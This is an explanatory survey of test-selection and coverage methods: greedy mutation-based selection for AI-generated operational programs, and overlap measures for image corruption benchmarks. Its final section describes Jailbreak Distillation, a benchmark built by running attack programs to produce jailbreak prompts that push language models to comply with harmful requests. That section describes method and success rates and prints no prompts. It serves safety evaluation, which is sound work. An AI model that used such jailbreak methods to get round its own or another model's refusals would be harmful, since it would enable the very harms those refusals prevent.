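Zhao, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Can test input selection methods for deep neural network guarantee test diversity?*, examined whether existing methods guarantee variety. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that the study found they do not. Researchers have since made variety an explicit goal. *SETS A Simple yet Effective DNN Test Selection Approach* (2026) aims to find distinct faults, on the premise that selecting on uncertainty alone may expose failures with the same underlying fault. It argues that searches like DeepGD's take too long on large datasets, and proposes a faster way of combining uncertainty with variety.

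Two other studies from 2026, Asgari and colleagues' comparison of task-selection methods and Wei and colleagues' study of recaptured photographs, still count failures without sorting them into types. A method could therefore do well in either study by finding the same weakness repeatedly.

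## Generated programs: choosing tests by what each one adds

Researchers who test image classifiers have to choose pictures before they know what mistakes those pictures will reveal. Testers of ordinary programs can get better information by deliberately breaking a program in hundreds of small ways and recording which tests expose each break. They can then choose each new test because it exposes breaks that their existing tests miss.

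Liu, Lyu and Zhang (2026) tried this in *FAULTLENS* on short operational programs written by AI, which read data about a running system and decide what it should do. The programs in the study choose which database indexes (structures that speed up searches) to switch on in each of 60 rounds. Such a program can run without errors and return only permitted actions, yet still change strategy a round late or react to the order in which records arrive. Checking every round against every kind of input takes 1,620 tests in three of the study's four simulated environments and 2,700 in the fourth. Liu and colleagues wanted a few dozen tests that would expose nearly the same faults.

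### Planted faults

A mutant is a copy of a program with one deliberate fault, such as an altered threshold. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's output or is invalid. This measures how sensitive the tests are to changes, but it doesn't show that the original program was right.

The study used 20 programs, five for each environment, and made 98 faulty copies (mutants) of each, or 1,960 in all. The researchers ran every test on every program and mutant, about 4.1 million runs, and recorded which tests caught which mutants. Of the mutants, 181 behaved exactly like the original on every test in the pool, so no selection of tests could have caught them. Another 60 were caught only by checks that don't involve running the tests, for example because they imported forbidden code. Each of the remaining 1,719 was caught by at least one test.

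The record can be used to compute a mutation score for any set of tests. Here, that score is the set's triggered coverage of a full-pool list in which each killable mutant counts as its own failure type.

Mutants are useful only if they resemble real faults. For ordinary software, the evidence that they do is fairly good. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites a study by Just and colleagues of 357 real faults in five applications. A mutant is coupled to a fault, roughly, if tests that kill the mutant also tend to detect the fault. Common kinds of mutant were coupled to 73% of the faults, but 17% of the faults were coupled to no mutant. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that the standard recipes for making mutants may produce too many simple slips in arithmetic or logic and too few faulty algorithms. For neural networks,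 *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) considered it an open question whether mutants resemble real faults.

Liu and colleagues wrote their own recipes and acknowledge that these may favour the test pool they had designed. For example, the pool includes eight values around every threshold, and one of the recipes damages thresholds.

### Greedy selection on a small table

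Choosing k tests that together expose as many faults as possible is called the maximum coverage problem. With 1,620 tests, there are about 10⁶⁷ possible sets of 32, too many to try.

In the invented table below, a 1 means that the test exposes the fault.

| Test | Fault 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
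| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Greedy selection of three tests works like this:

1. Test A exposes the most faults, so greedy selection takes it and crosses out faults 1 to 6.
2. Among the faults that remain, B and C expose none, while D and E expose one each. The tie goes to D, which comes first in the alphabet, and fault 7 is crossed out.
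3. Test E exposes fault 8, which completes the set. Coverage is 8/8.

The simpler method is to rank the tests by their totals and take the top three, A, B and C. These expose only faults 1 to 6, for a coverage of 6/8, because B and C are near-duplicates of A. The ten possible sets of three tests expose 7.2 faults on average, so ranking by totals does worse than random selection here, and it picks the worst of the ten sets. Software testers call the two methods "Total" and "Additional", and *WITNESS* (2025) uses these names for ordering tests by the mutants they kill.

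### Why greedy selection reaches at least 63%

Greedy selection does not always find the best set, because it cannot drop a test once it has chosen it. With a budget of two tests, it picks A and then D, which together expose seven faults, while D and E would expose all eight.

There is a limit to how bad such mistakes can get. Lecture notes by Maheshwari, *Max k-coverage*, give a short proof. Suppose the best set of k tests exposes M faults, and greedy selection has exposed G so far. The k tests in the best set together expose at least M − G faults that greedy selection has not reached. At least one of those tests must therefore expose (M − G)/k new faults or more. The next greedy pick exposes at least as many, since it is the test with the most new faults. Each pick thus closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of M, which gives

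greedy coverage ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × best possible coverage

The guaranteed share is 75% for two tests and 68% for four. As the number of tests k grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the two-test example above, greedy selection reached 87.5% of the best possible result. Maheshwari constructs a case with k = 2 in which the share gets arbitrarily close to 75%, so the bound for two tests can't be improved.

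The underlying property is diminishing returns, which computer scientists call submodularity. Panigrahi and Kell (2017), in *Lecture 2*, show that the same guarantee holds for any measure in which adding a test never lowers the score and never raises it more for a larger set than for a smaller set contained in it. Coverage has both properties, whether it counts single faults or types.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible coverage unless P = NP, but greedy selection usually does far better. In *On the Average-Case Performance of Greedy for Maximum Coverage*, Balkanski, Chatzitheodorou and Sentenac (2026) cite earlier work on real data where it reached at least 95% of the best whenever the budget was 50 or more. They also prove that on random tables its average result always beats the worst case by a fixed margin. It did worst on tables where each item covers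 only a few elements and the budget is roughly what full coverage would need. In one such case, with two elements per item, it averaged at most 94% of the best.

The guarantee applies only to the table that the tester used for selection. FaultLens uses experiments to examine how well the chosen tests work on a program written later.

### Results on later programs

Liu and colleagues had an AI generate each environment's program five times. They ranked the tests using mutants of the first three generations and then measured coverage on 582 killable mutants of the last two. They dropped three of the 20 programs for failing basic checks, so the 582 mutants came from seven programs.

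The study compared four rankings. "Active greedy" is the method described above. The hybrid alternates between active greedy and a second ranking, explained below. All figures are percentages of the 582 mutants, and the random figures are averages over 200 random orderings per environment.

| Ranking | 4 tests | 8 tests | 16 tests | 32 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.9 | 76.9 | 89.2 | 95.6 |
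| Frequency ranking | 55.2 | 66.5 | 77.7 | 81.8 |
| Active greedy | 86.4 | 96.4 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Hybrid | 77.7 | 91.9 | 98.1 | 99.0 |

Frequency ranking, the "Total" method from the small table, did worse than random at every size. It ranks tests by how many training mutants each one kills on its own, not by how common the faults are. It never updates these counts, so a test gets full credit for mutants that earlier picks have already killed.

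Active greedy uses the same kill counts and starts with the same test, so its 16.3-point lead at 32 tests comes entirely from recounting after each pick. Kill counts are useful, but choosing tests by them without recounting did worse than choosing tests without any information.

Random selection did well, partly because some of the faults were easy to detect. For example, nearly every kind of test exposes a program that exceeds its action limit. With 64 tests, random selection averaged 98.1%, the same as active greedy. Greedy selection mattered most for the smallest sets.

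Running fewer tests also saved little time in this study. The full pool took a median of 59 milliseconds per program, most of it spent starting the process. Liu and colleagues expect larger savings when each test calls a slow external system.

### Exploring for unfamiliar faults

Active greedy stayed at 98.1% from 16 tests to 64, probably because it had already killed every training mutant it could. Once it has, every remaining test adds zero, and FaultLens chooses among them by test ID, which has little to do with faults. *WITNESS* handles this situation by resetting the counts and starting again.

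The hybrid takes every second test from an exploratory ranking, which is also greedy but ignores mutants and covers features of the tests, such as the kind of input and the block of five rounds in which the test takes place. With only four tests, two come from this ranking, and the hybrid trails active greedy by 8.7 points. The two methods are level at 16 tests, and at 32 the hybrid has a small lead of 576 mutants to 571. With 128 tests, active greedy reaches 100% while the hybrid stays at 99.1%.

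A second experiment supports exploration more strongly. The mutants come in families, one for each recipe, and in the first experiment every family appeared in both the training and the later programs. Liu and colleagues therefore removed one family at a time from training and measured how well 32 tests exposed that family in the later programs. Average coverage was 84.6% for active greedy and 94.9% for the hybrid. The hybrid did at least as well as active greedy in all eleven families that running the tests can expose, but it exposed only 68.8% of the mutants that act in the wrong round. A tester who trusts the list of known faults can safely choose active greedy for a very small test set, but exploration seems worthwhile if new kinds of fault are likely.

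At 32 tests in the first experiment, the hybrid missed six mutants, all in Burst, an environment that simulates sudden incidents. Coverage in the other three environments had reached 100% by 16 tests. Burst supplied two of the seven later programs, so if the mutants were spread evenly, its coverage was about 96%, compared with 99.0% overall.

### From single faults to fault types

The coverage figures in the table above count individual mutants. To get failure-type coverage, one has to group them. Liu and colleagues have 13 families:

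| Group | Families |
|---|---|
| Basic rules | forbidden import, hidden state, unknown action, exceeded budget |
| Timing | skipped rounds, shifted rounds, partial schedule |
| Reading the input | dropped records, duplicates, order, thresholds, templates |
| Choice of action | one action substituted for another |

Grouping faults by type can greatly change the result. Suppose faults 1 to 6 in the small table are damaged thresholds, fault 7 makes the program sensitive to order, and fault 8 makes it count duplicates. Tests A, B and C expose 75% of the faults but only one of the three types. If a tester merges the first six columns into one, greedy selection picks D and then E, which together cover all three types. But test D alone would then count as covering thresholds, although it misses three of the six threshold faults.

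In the experiment with missing families, the score is the share of mutants exposed in each combination of environment and family, averaged over the 42 combinations that contain mutants. A small family counts as much as a large one, but exposing one mutant in a family with several doesn't earn full credit. Liu and colleagues do not report which families the six missed mutants in Burst belong to, so those mutants could represent one weakness or several.

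### Why top-ranked mutants cluster in the code

Taking the top of a ranking can cause the same problem when testers select mutants instead of tests. Testers select mutants because running every mutant of a large program takes too much computation. Rostami, Sohn and Papadakis (2026), in *Where Does the Budget Go?*, studied two machine-learning models that score mutants. FaRM predicts which mutants will lead testers to real faults, and Subsuming predicts which mutants are such that any test that kills them will also kill others.

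The researchers first took the top 2% of mutants in small C programs, averaging 36 lines, each with a known fault. In about half of the programs, the selection contained no mutant on the faulty line (53.6% for FaRM and 50.8% for Subsuming). Both models still had a higher average chance of revealing the fault than random selection (63% for FaRM and 60% for Subsuming, compared with 52%), because a test that kills a mutant on one line can expose a fault on another.

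On 45 real faults from four large C projects, concentrating mutants on a few lines reduced fault detection more. A typical Subsuming selection reached only 5% of the lines that had mutants and drew 69% of its mutants from five lines. Its chance of revealing the fault was 49%, compared with 84% for random selection. FaRM's chance was 75%, which was not significantly different from random.

To keep the selection from concentrating in a few places, Rostami and colleagues propose grouping the mutants by line, taking the best-scoring mutant from each line, and repeating until the budget runs out. This raised Subsuming to 85% and FaRM to 86% on the large projects. Spreading random picks over the lines gave only 80%, so the scores still helped once the picks were spread out. Several other ways of spreading the picks worked about as well as grouping by line.

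### How many tests are enough

FaultLens takes the number of tests as given. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, use linear algebra to estimate how many a tester needs. They work with wrong answers to programming-contest problems, and their table has a row for each wrong program and a column for each test. A 1 means that the program fails the test. This is their example:

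| Wrong program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third column is the sum of the first two, so the results of tests 1 and 2 determine the result of test 3. The other three columns are independent, so the table has rank three. Tests 1, 2 and 4 can therefore tell apart every error pattern that all four tests can, and they also catch every wrong program.

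The rank is only an upper bound on the number of tests needed to expose every fault. Tests 3 and 4 alone catch all four programs, though they don't distinguish w₁ from w₂. In the eight-fault table above, the rank is five, but tests D and E expose all eight faults. Whether a tester needs to distinguish faults or only expose them depends on the purpose. *Empirical Evaluation of Mutation-based Test Prioritization Techniques* (2017) describes a greedy method for each. One maximises the number of newly killed mutants, and the other maximises the number of mutants newly distinguished from each other.

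Luo and colleagues used the rank to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for tools that write tests. For each contest problem, they kept a number of wrong programs equal to the rank, choosing ones that fail different tests. TC-Bench has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, less than 2% of the original submissions. On a sample of 100 problems, one tool caught almost all the wrong programs in the full collection but only a little over half of those in TC-Bench. Repeated easy errors had inflated its score on the full collection, but some of the drop occurred because the researchers also removed programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, which made the benchmark harder.

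### Variety among the picks

A varied set of tests does not necessarily cover the pool. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) shows the difference in a related problem, where a developer wants to run a new language model on a few benchmarks and predict its scores on the rest. One method, entropy, repeatedly adds the benchmark that the selected ones predict worst. Another, facility location, is a form of greedy coverage that adds the benchmark that most improves the match between each benchmark in the pool and the most similar one in the selected set.

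Smola compared the methods on 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The five subjects that entropy selected were more varied, with an average correlation of 0.66 between them, compared with 0.71 for facility location. But facility location predicted the remaining scores slightly better, explaining 91.9% of their variance, compared with 91.3% for entropy. On a collection of 114 benchmarks with many missing scores, facility location explained 61% and entropy 50%. Entropy tends to pick outliers, which differ from everything already selected but predict the other scores poorly.

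A third method, hub, ranks benchmarks once by their average correlation with all the others and takes the top few. Like frequency ranking in FaultLens, it selects near-duplicates. With five MMLU subjects, it explained 87.5% of the variance, less than the 89.0% for random selection.

The entropy method maximises the same kind of determinant as DeepGD's geometric diversity, so DeepGD might also favour outliers. A benchmark that predicts no other is useless for estimating scores, but outliers could help in a search for failures, because a test unlike any other may be the only one that exposes a rare fault. The exploring half of FaultLens tries to cover the features found across the whole pool, so it doesn't rely on unusualness alone.

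Coverage also depends on what the tester includes in the pool. When Smola left a whole group of benchmarks out of the selection, the chosen benchmarks predicted that group no better than randomly chosen ones.

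## Image corruption benchmarks: finding the kinds of damage ImageNet-C misses

A benchmark can leave out whole kinds of test because nobody thought of them. ImageNet-C, which researchers have used since 2019 to test image classifiers on damaged pictures, contains fifteen kinds of damage. In 2021 a team from Grenoble's university and the company Atos found two more kinds that none of the fifteen represents. Three classifiers that did well on ImageNet-C did worse than an ordinary classifier on both of these.

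### What ImageNet-C measures

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the benchmark from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote programs that damage the photographs in fifteen ways, which they call corruptions:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
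| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes in five severities, for 75 versions in all. A model's corruption error (CE) for one type is

CE = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

AlexNet, an older network, is the baseline and scores 100 on every corruption type. Lower scores are better. Mean CE, the main measure, is the unweighted average over the fifteen types. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, has a mean CE of 76.7, with individual scores ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass.

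A better average score on ImageNet-C doesn't guarantee better robustness in general, although Hendrycks and Dietterich expected that progress on the benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains" because the corruptions are numerous and diverse. Three noises and four blurs make up nearly half of the average, so a model that improves by 30 points on each of the noises and on nothing else lowers its mean corruption error by 6 points. Damage that isn't on the list has no weight, so a model can get much worse at handling it while its score improves.

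### Measuring overlap by training models

A benchmark doesn't need to contain every kind of damage if some kinds stand in for others. Earlier researchers had noticed, for example, that training a network on pictures blurred by camera shake also helps it with pictures that are out of focus. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, turned this into a measurement. To compare corruptions A and B, they do the following:

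1. They train three copies of one network with identical settings. The standard copy trains on clean images only. For model A, they apply corruption A to half of the images in each training batch, and for model B they do the same with corruption B.
2. They test all three copies on clean images, on images with corruption A and on images with corruption B.
3. For each copy and each corruption they compute a robustness score R, which is accuracy on the corrupted images divided by accuracy on the clean ones.
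4. They calculate how much of the benefit of training on B a model gets by training on A instead, and vice versa, and average the two.

Written out, with R(model, corruption) for the robustness score:

gain on B from A = [R(A, B) − R(standard, B)] ÷ [R(B, B) − R(standard, B)]

gain on A from B = [R(B, A) − R(standard, A)] ÷ [R(A, A) − R(standard, A)]

overlap = the mean of the two gains, or 0 if the mean is negative

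Suppose the robustness scores are these (the numbers are invented):

| Model | R on blur | R on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Trained on blur | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Trained on noise | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Training on noise raises the score on noise by 0.40, and training on blur raises it by 0.20, so the first ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 0.5. Training on blur raises the score on blur by 0.50, and training on noise raises it by 0.10, so the second ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 0.2. The overlap between noise and blur is the mean of the two ratios, 0.35. A corruption's overlap with itself is 1.

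Laugros and colleagues consider a corruption not covered by a benchmark if it has zero overlap with every corruption in that benchmark. This rule identifies corruptions that are not covered, but it doesn't set a minimum overlap for counting one as covered. The overlap can also be zero when training on one corruption helps with the other, because the formula averages the two directions before it sets negative values to zero. For example, if training on A helps with B by 0.3 and training on B hurts with A by 0.3, the overlap is zero.

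One trained model per corruption is enough to compute the overlap for all 105 pairs of the fifteen corruptions. Laugros and colleagues used a tenth of ImageNet's classes and two network designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Training the thirty models took two weeks on one graphics card, and the two designs gave very similar results. The noise corruptions overlapped strongly with one another. All the corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped to a large extent.

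### Border and obstruction

Laugros and colleagues then programmed more corruptions, such as rain and shearing, and found two that overlapped with none of the fifteen. "Border" paints a band 10 to 45 pixels wide around the edge of the picture in a single random shade. "Obstruction" paints a square with sides of 50 to 120 pixels at a random position. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the widest border hides about 64% of the picture and the largest square hides about 29%.

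If the rule is right, a model can become robust to ImageNet-C without becoming robust to these. The researchers tested this on four published versions of ResNet-50, each trained on altered images for robustness. SIN+IN adds pictures repainted in other styles, AugMix layers several simple edits, ANT adds noise that a second program has learned to make as harmful as possible, and DeepAugment alters a network's internal representation of each image. The table gives CE scores, so lower is better. The ImageNet-C column combines two subtotals from the paper.

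| Model | ImageNet-C | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 77 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 70 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 64 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 61 | 60 | 72 |

SIN+IN, ANT and DeepAugment all beat the standard model on ImageNet-C but did worse than it on both new corruptions, border and obstruction. DeepAugment was the best of the five models on ImageNet-C and the worst on the other two corruptions. AugMix was the exception, improving slightly on border and matching the standard model on obstruction. Its results are still consistent with the rule that robustness to ImageNet-C gives no assurance of robustness to damage the benchmark doesn't cover.

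The test covers only four robust models, though. Laugros and colleagues also did not run them on new corruptions that overlap with ImageNet-C, so they can't rule out that the models do badly on most new corruptions, whether or not those overlap with it.

A separate study from the same year makes the result more believable. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) looked for kinds of damage missing from ImageNet-C without training a model for each corruption. They ran clean and damaged versions of the same images through one trained network and recorded how its internal features changed on average. Two corruptions count as similar if they change the features in similar ways. From 30 new corruptions, they picked the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C, while keeping the average difficulty for an ordinary ResNet-50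 about the same, and called the resulting benchmark ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar").

One of the ten, checkerboard, blots out parts of the picture, much as border and obstruction do. These are plain error rates in percent:

| Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Checkerboard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | 49.4 |
| SIN+IN | 52.4 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 46.1 |
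| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 56.9 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 53.9 |

On the checkerboard corruption, the same three methods again did worse than ordinary training, and AugMix again did better. Two groups used different ways to find damage that ImageNet-C doesn't cover, and both got this pattern. That is fairly good evidence that ImageNet-C missed damage that hides parts of a picture.

Averaged over all ten corruptions in ImageNet-C̄, every training method that Mintun and colleagues tested still beat ordinary training, though by less than on ImageNet-C. The methods' errors were 0.7 to 7.3 points higher than on ImageNet-C. These averages also depend on which corruptions are included. Without checkerboard and one kind of noise, two of the methods would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training.

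### Coverage and balance across categories

Finding a gap in a benchmark doesn't show how much of each kind of damage it should contain. ImageNet-C has too much of some kinds. Laugros and colleagues split its corruptions into the eight that overlap most with the rest (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the remaining seven. The four robust models improved on the standard ResNet-50 by 10 to 22 points on the first group and by only 5 to 10 on the second. ANT improved by 21 points on the first group and 5 on the second.

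Their first remedy was to add a corruption only if it overlaps with none already in the benchmark, which resembles greedy selection. Their second paper, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), tested what makes a benchmark useful, and the results partly undercut that advice.

The researchers computed the overlap between every pair of 40 corruptions, then used a clustering program to group corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five cover spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is mixed. To check the categories, the researchers ran 21 ImageNet classifiers on all 40 corruptions. The models' accuracy losses on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions belonged to the same category, compared with 0.10 if they belonged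 to different ones.

These six categories can serve as a reference list, so a benchmark with corruptions from three of them has a coverage of 50%. Laugros and colleagues generated 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs and tested how well each benchmark predicted robustness to images without synthetic corruption. They took those images from five existing test sets: ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-V2 (new images collected with ImageNet's original method) and ObjectNet (objects at odd angles or against odd backgrounds). For each benchmark, they correlated how much accuracy the 21 models lost on the synthetic corruptions with how much they lost on each of the five sets.

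To study balance, meaning how evenly the corruptions are spread over the categories, they took the 1,000 benchmarks with two corruptions from each category and made 5,000 altered benchmarks by swapping between one and five corruptions in each. Every swap had to make the spread less even while keeping all six categories represented. After five swaps that favor the same category, that category has seven of the twelve corruptions and the others have one each.

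| Design | Corruptions | Coverage | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 from each of 2 categories | 6 | 33% | 0.668 |
| 2 from each of 3 categories | 6 | 50% | 0.694 |
| 1 from each of 6 categories | 6 | 100% | 0.716 |
| 3 from each of 4 categories | 12 | 67% | 0.720 |
| 2 from each of 6 categories | 12 | 100% | 0.740 |
| 7 from one category, 1 from each of the others | 12 | 100% | 0.680 |
| 3 from each of 6 categories | 18 | 100% | 0.748 |

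The table separates the effect of coverage from that of balance. With six evenly spread corruptions, raising coverage from 33% to 100% raised the correlation with natural robustness by 0.048. With twelve, raising it from 67% to 100% added 0.020. With twelve corruptions and full coverage, the most lopsided spread lowered the correlation by 0.060. Twelve lopsided corruptions from all six categories predicted natural robustness less well than six spread evenly over three categories. A set with 100% coverage can therefore be a worse predictor than one with 50% coverage if nearly all its weight falls on one category.

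Mild imbalance between categories did little harm. A spread of 4, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 corruptions still gave a correlation of 0.733. Adding corruptions from categories that were already covered helped, provided that every category got the same number. Going from one per category to three raised the correlation from 0.716 to 0.748. The earlier rule against any overlap would have excluded most of those extra corruptions.

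ImageNet-C scored 0.702, lower than balanced benchmarks with fewer than half as many corruptions. It scored much lower than the balanced benchmarks on drawings, artistic renditions and the deliberately hard photographs. It scored slightly higher on ObjectNet, and higher on ImageNet-V2, with 0.857 against 0.785 for the largest balanced benchmark. Laugros and colleagues had no explanation for the ImageNet-V2 result.

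With only 21 models, a single correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.89, so these differences are small relative to the uncertainty. The comparisons are more reliable than that interval suggests, because every benchmark used the same models and the most lopsided design had a lower correlation than the most even one on all five natural test sets. But the gap could be different with another set of models.

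The lopsided benchmarks may have done badly partly because of which categories dominated them, and not only because they were unbalanced. The smallest category has only three corruptions, so only a larger category can supply seven.

### What overlap depends on

An overlap score is specific to the networks and corruption strengths used to measure it. Both designs in the first paper are convolutional networks trained from scratch on clean photographs. Many current models are trained on huge collections of web images, which already include blurred and compressed pictures. The formula may be unreliable for these models because it divides by the improvement from training on a corruption. If a model already handles the corruption well, that improvement is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value.

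Laugros and colleagues did not test how overlap changes with severity. A border five pixels wide might hardly affect any model, and its overlap scores would then mean little. ImageNet-C's severity levels are also not comparable from one corruption to another. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each level changes an image and found that elastic stretching did more damage at level 2 than at level 5. Severity can also change which model looks best. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add realistic snow, fog and other changes in gradual steps, and found that the ranking of more than 40 classifiers changed with both the type of change and its strength.

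A harder problem is that someone has to think of the 40 candidates. Any natural damage that resembles none of them is missing from the six categories, and a benchmark can then reach full coverage without it. Even damage with a familiar name may be missing in practice. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions with street photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their models label every pixel of a scene instead of naming one object. Average performance on the synthetic damage correlated at 0.759 with performance on the real photographs, which the researchers took as support for synthetic tests. The individual types varied much more:

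| Synthetic damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. A tester who counted real fog as covered because the benchmark has a corruption called "fog" would overstate the benchmark's coverage.

Starting from the ways a camera can go wrong is one way to depend less on the candidates. Becker and colleagues sort damage into twelve groups by where it arises, from the weather in front of the lens to the cable behind the sensor, and by how it looks. The fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions fall into eight of these groups, and an extended set of nineteen falls into nine. The extended set misses obstruction of the view, faults in data transfer and faults that appear only in video. Laugros and colleagues had already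 found the first of these gaps by training models. Becker and colleagues also sort a set of 24 distortions from research on image quality and a set of 16 camera failures. Each of these covers nine groups, and the three sets together cover all twelve. The groups are based on the origin and look of the damage, so two corruptions in the same group need not be equally hard for a model.

### Replacements and additions since 2025

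Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C has lost much of its value as a test of unfamiliar damage, because models trained on web images have already seen most of it. Their replacement has six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Two of the six, Stickers and Geometric Shapes, cover parts of the object. One large model classified 99.8% of undamaged pictures correctly but only 24.6% of those with Stickers, its lowest score of the six. The pictures are hard for people too, and the best model easily outperformed the best of 19 human participants on both Stickers and Geometric Shapes.

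LAION-C therefore fills the gap for hidden objects, although Li and colleagues chose its distortions by hand rather than by measuring coverage. They looked for distortions that were rare, difficult and relevant to recognising objects. The resulting set can show how well a model handles unfamiliar distortions, but it isn't meant to represent the damage that real cameras produce.

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that answer questions about pictures. It selects test items for which the models' answers change when the picture is damaged, while keeping items from all six source benchmarks and a broad range of subjects. Coverage of sources and subjects is separate from coverage of kinds of damage.

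ImageNet-C is still in use. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adjust a model while it is running, lists it among the main benchmarks, along with sets of drawings and artistic renditions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a training method, reports separate scores for ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C̄ and ImageNet-3DCC, a set of twelve corruptions that take the depth of the scene into account. Separate scores let readers see whether a gain on ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions carries over to the other 22. Some of the 37 probably overlap, and the scores don't show how many distinct kinds of damage they cover. Measuring that would require one trained model per corruption and a standard model for comparison, which at the 2021 pace would take less than three weeks on a single graphics card.

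## Jailbreak Distillation: a safety benchmark selected for success or for coverage

Requiring a benchmark to cover every failure type could lower its success rate, because its builders have less freedom to choose the tests that succeed most often. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a safety benchmark for language models. Selecting 500 prompts purely for success left out 45 of the 200 original harmful requests. Bringing all 45 back lowered the average success rate from 81.8% to 80.3%.

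The prompts are jailbreaks, written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Programs can write jailbreaks, but they usually write different ones for each model, which makes the results hard to compare. A fixed set of prompts solves that problem but becomes outdated, because developers may train on it and newer models may refuse all of it. The researchers, from Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, therefore run the programs once, keep the best prompts as a fixed benchmark, and repeat the process when they need a new one.

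### From 200 goals to 500 prompts

Each prompt in the candidate pool targets one "seed goal", a harmful request in plain words. The goals come from *HarmBench*, a benchmark that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built to compare automated attacks. They had GPT-4 merge the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, which guided them in writing 510 requests by hand for actions that would break laws or widely held norms. Zhang and colleagues used the 200 "standard" requests, which exclude those for copyrighted text and those that come with a picture or a background document.

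The researchers ran four attack programs on every goal, aiming at four small "development models": Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. They then chose 500 prompts from the pool, using a selection rule based on each prompt's results on these four models. They tested the 500 on ten models that had played no part in the selection, including GPT-4o, o1 and a version of Llama 3 hardened against jailbreaks. Another language model judged whether each answer fulfilled the goal. The researchers built a second benchmark with four programs that attack over several turns of conversation.

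### Four measures

Zhang and colleagues judge a benchmark by four numbers:

effectiveness = mean over models of [(prompts that succeed against the model) ÷ (prompts in the benchmark)]

coverage = (goals with at least one prompt in the benchmark) ÷ (all goals)

versatility = mean over models of [(goals with at least one prompt that succeeds against the model) ÷ (all goals)]

separability = (pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap) ÷ (all pairs of models)

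Effectiveness is the hit rate averaged over models. If each goal counts as a failure type, coverage is the same as targeted coverage, and versatility is triggered coverage averaged over models. Versatility cannot exceed coverage, because a goal without a prompt cannot produce a success.

Separability concerns the models' success rates. Jailbreak Distillation estimates a confidence interval for each rate by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test results at random many times and measuring how much the rate varies. The printed formula refers to the development models, but this is evidently a mistake, since ten models form 45 pairs and every published value is a multiple of 1/45.

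### Three ways to choose the prompts

The selection problem is to choose a set P of n prompts from the pool:

maximise effectiveness of P on the development models, subject to coverage of P ≥ α

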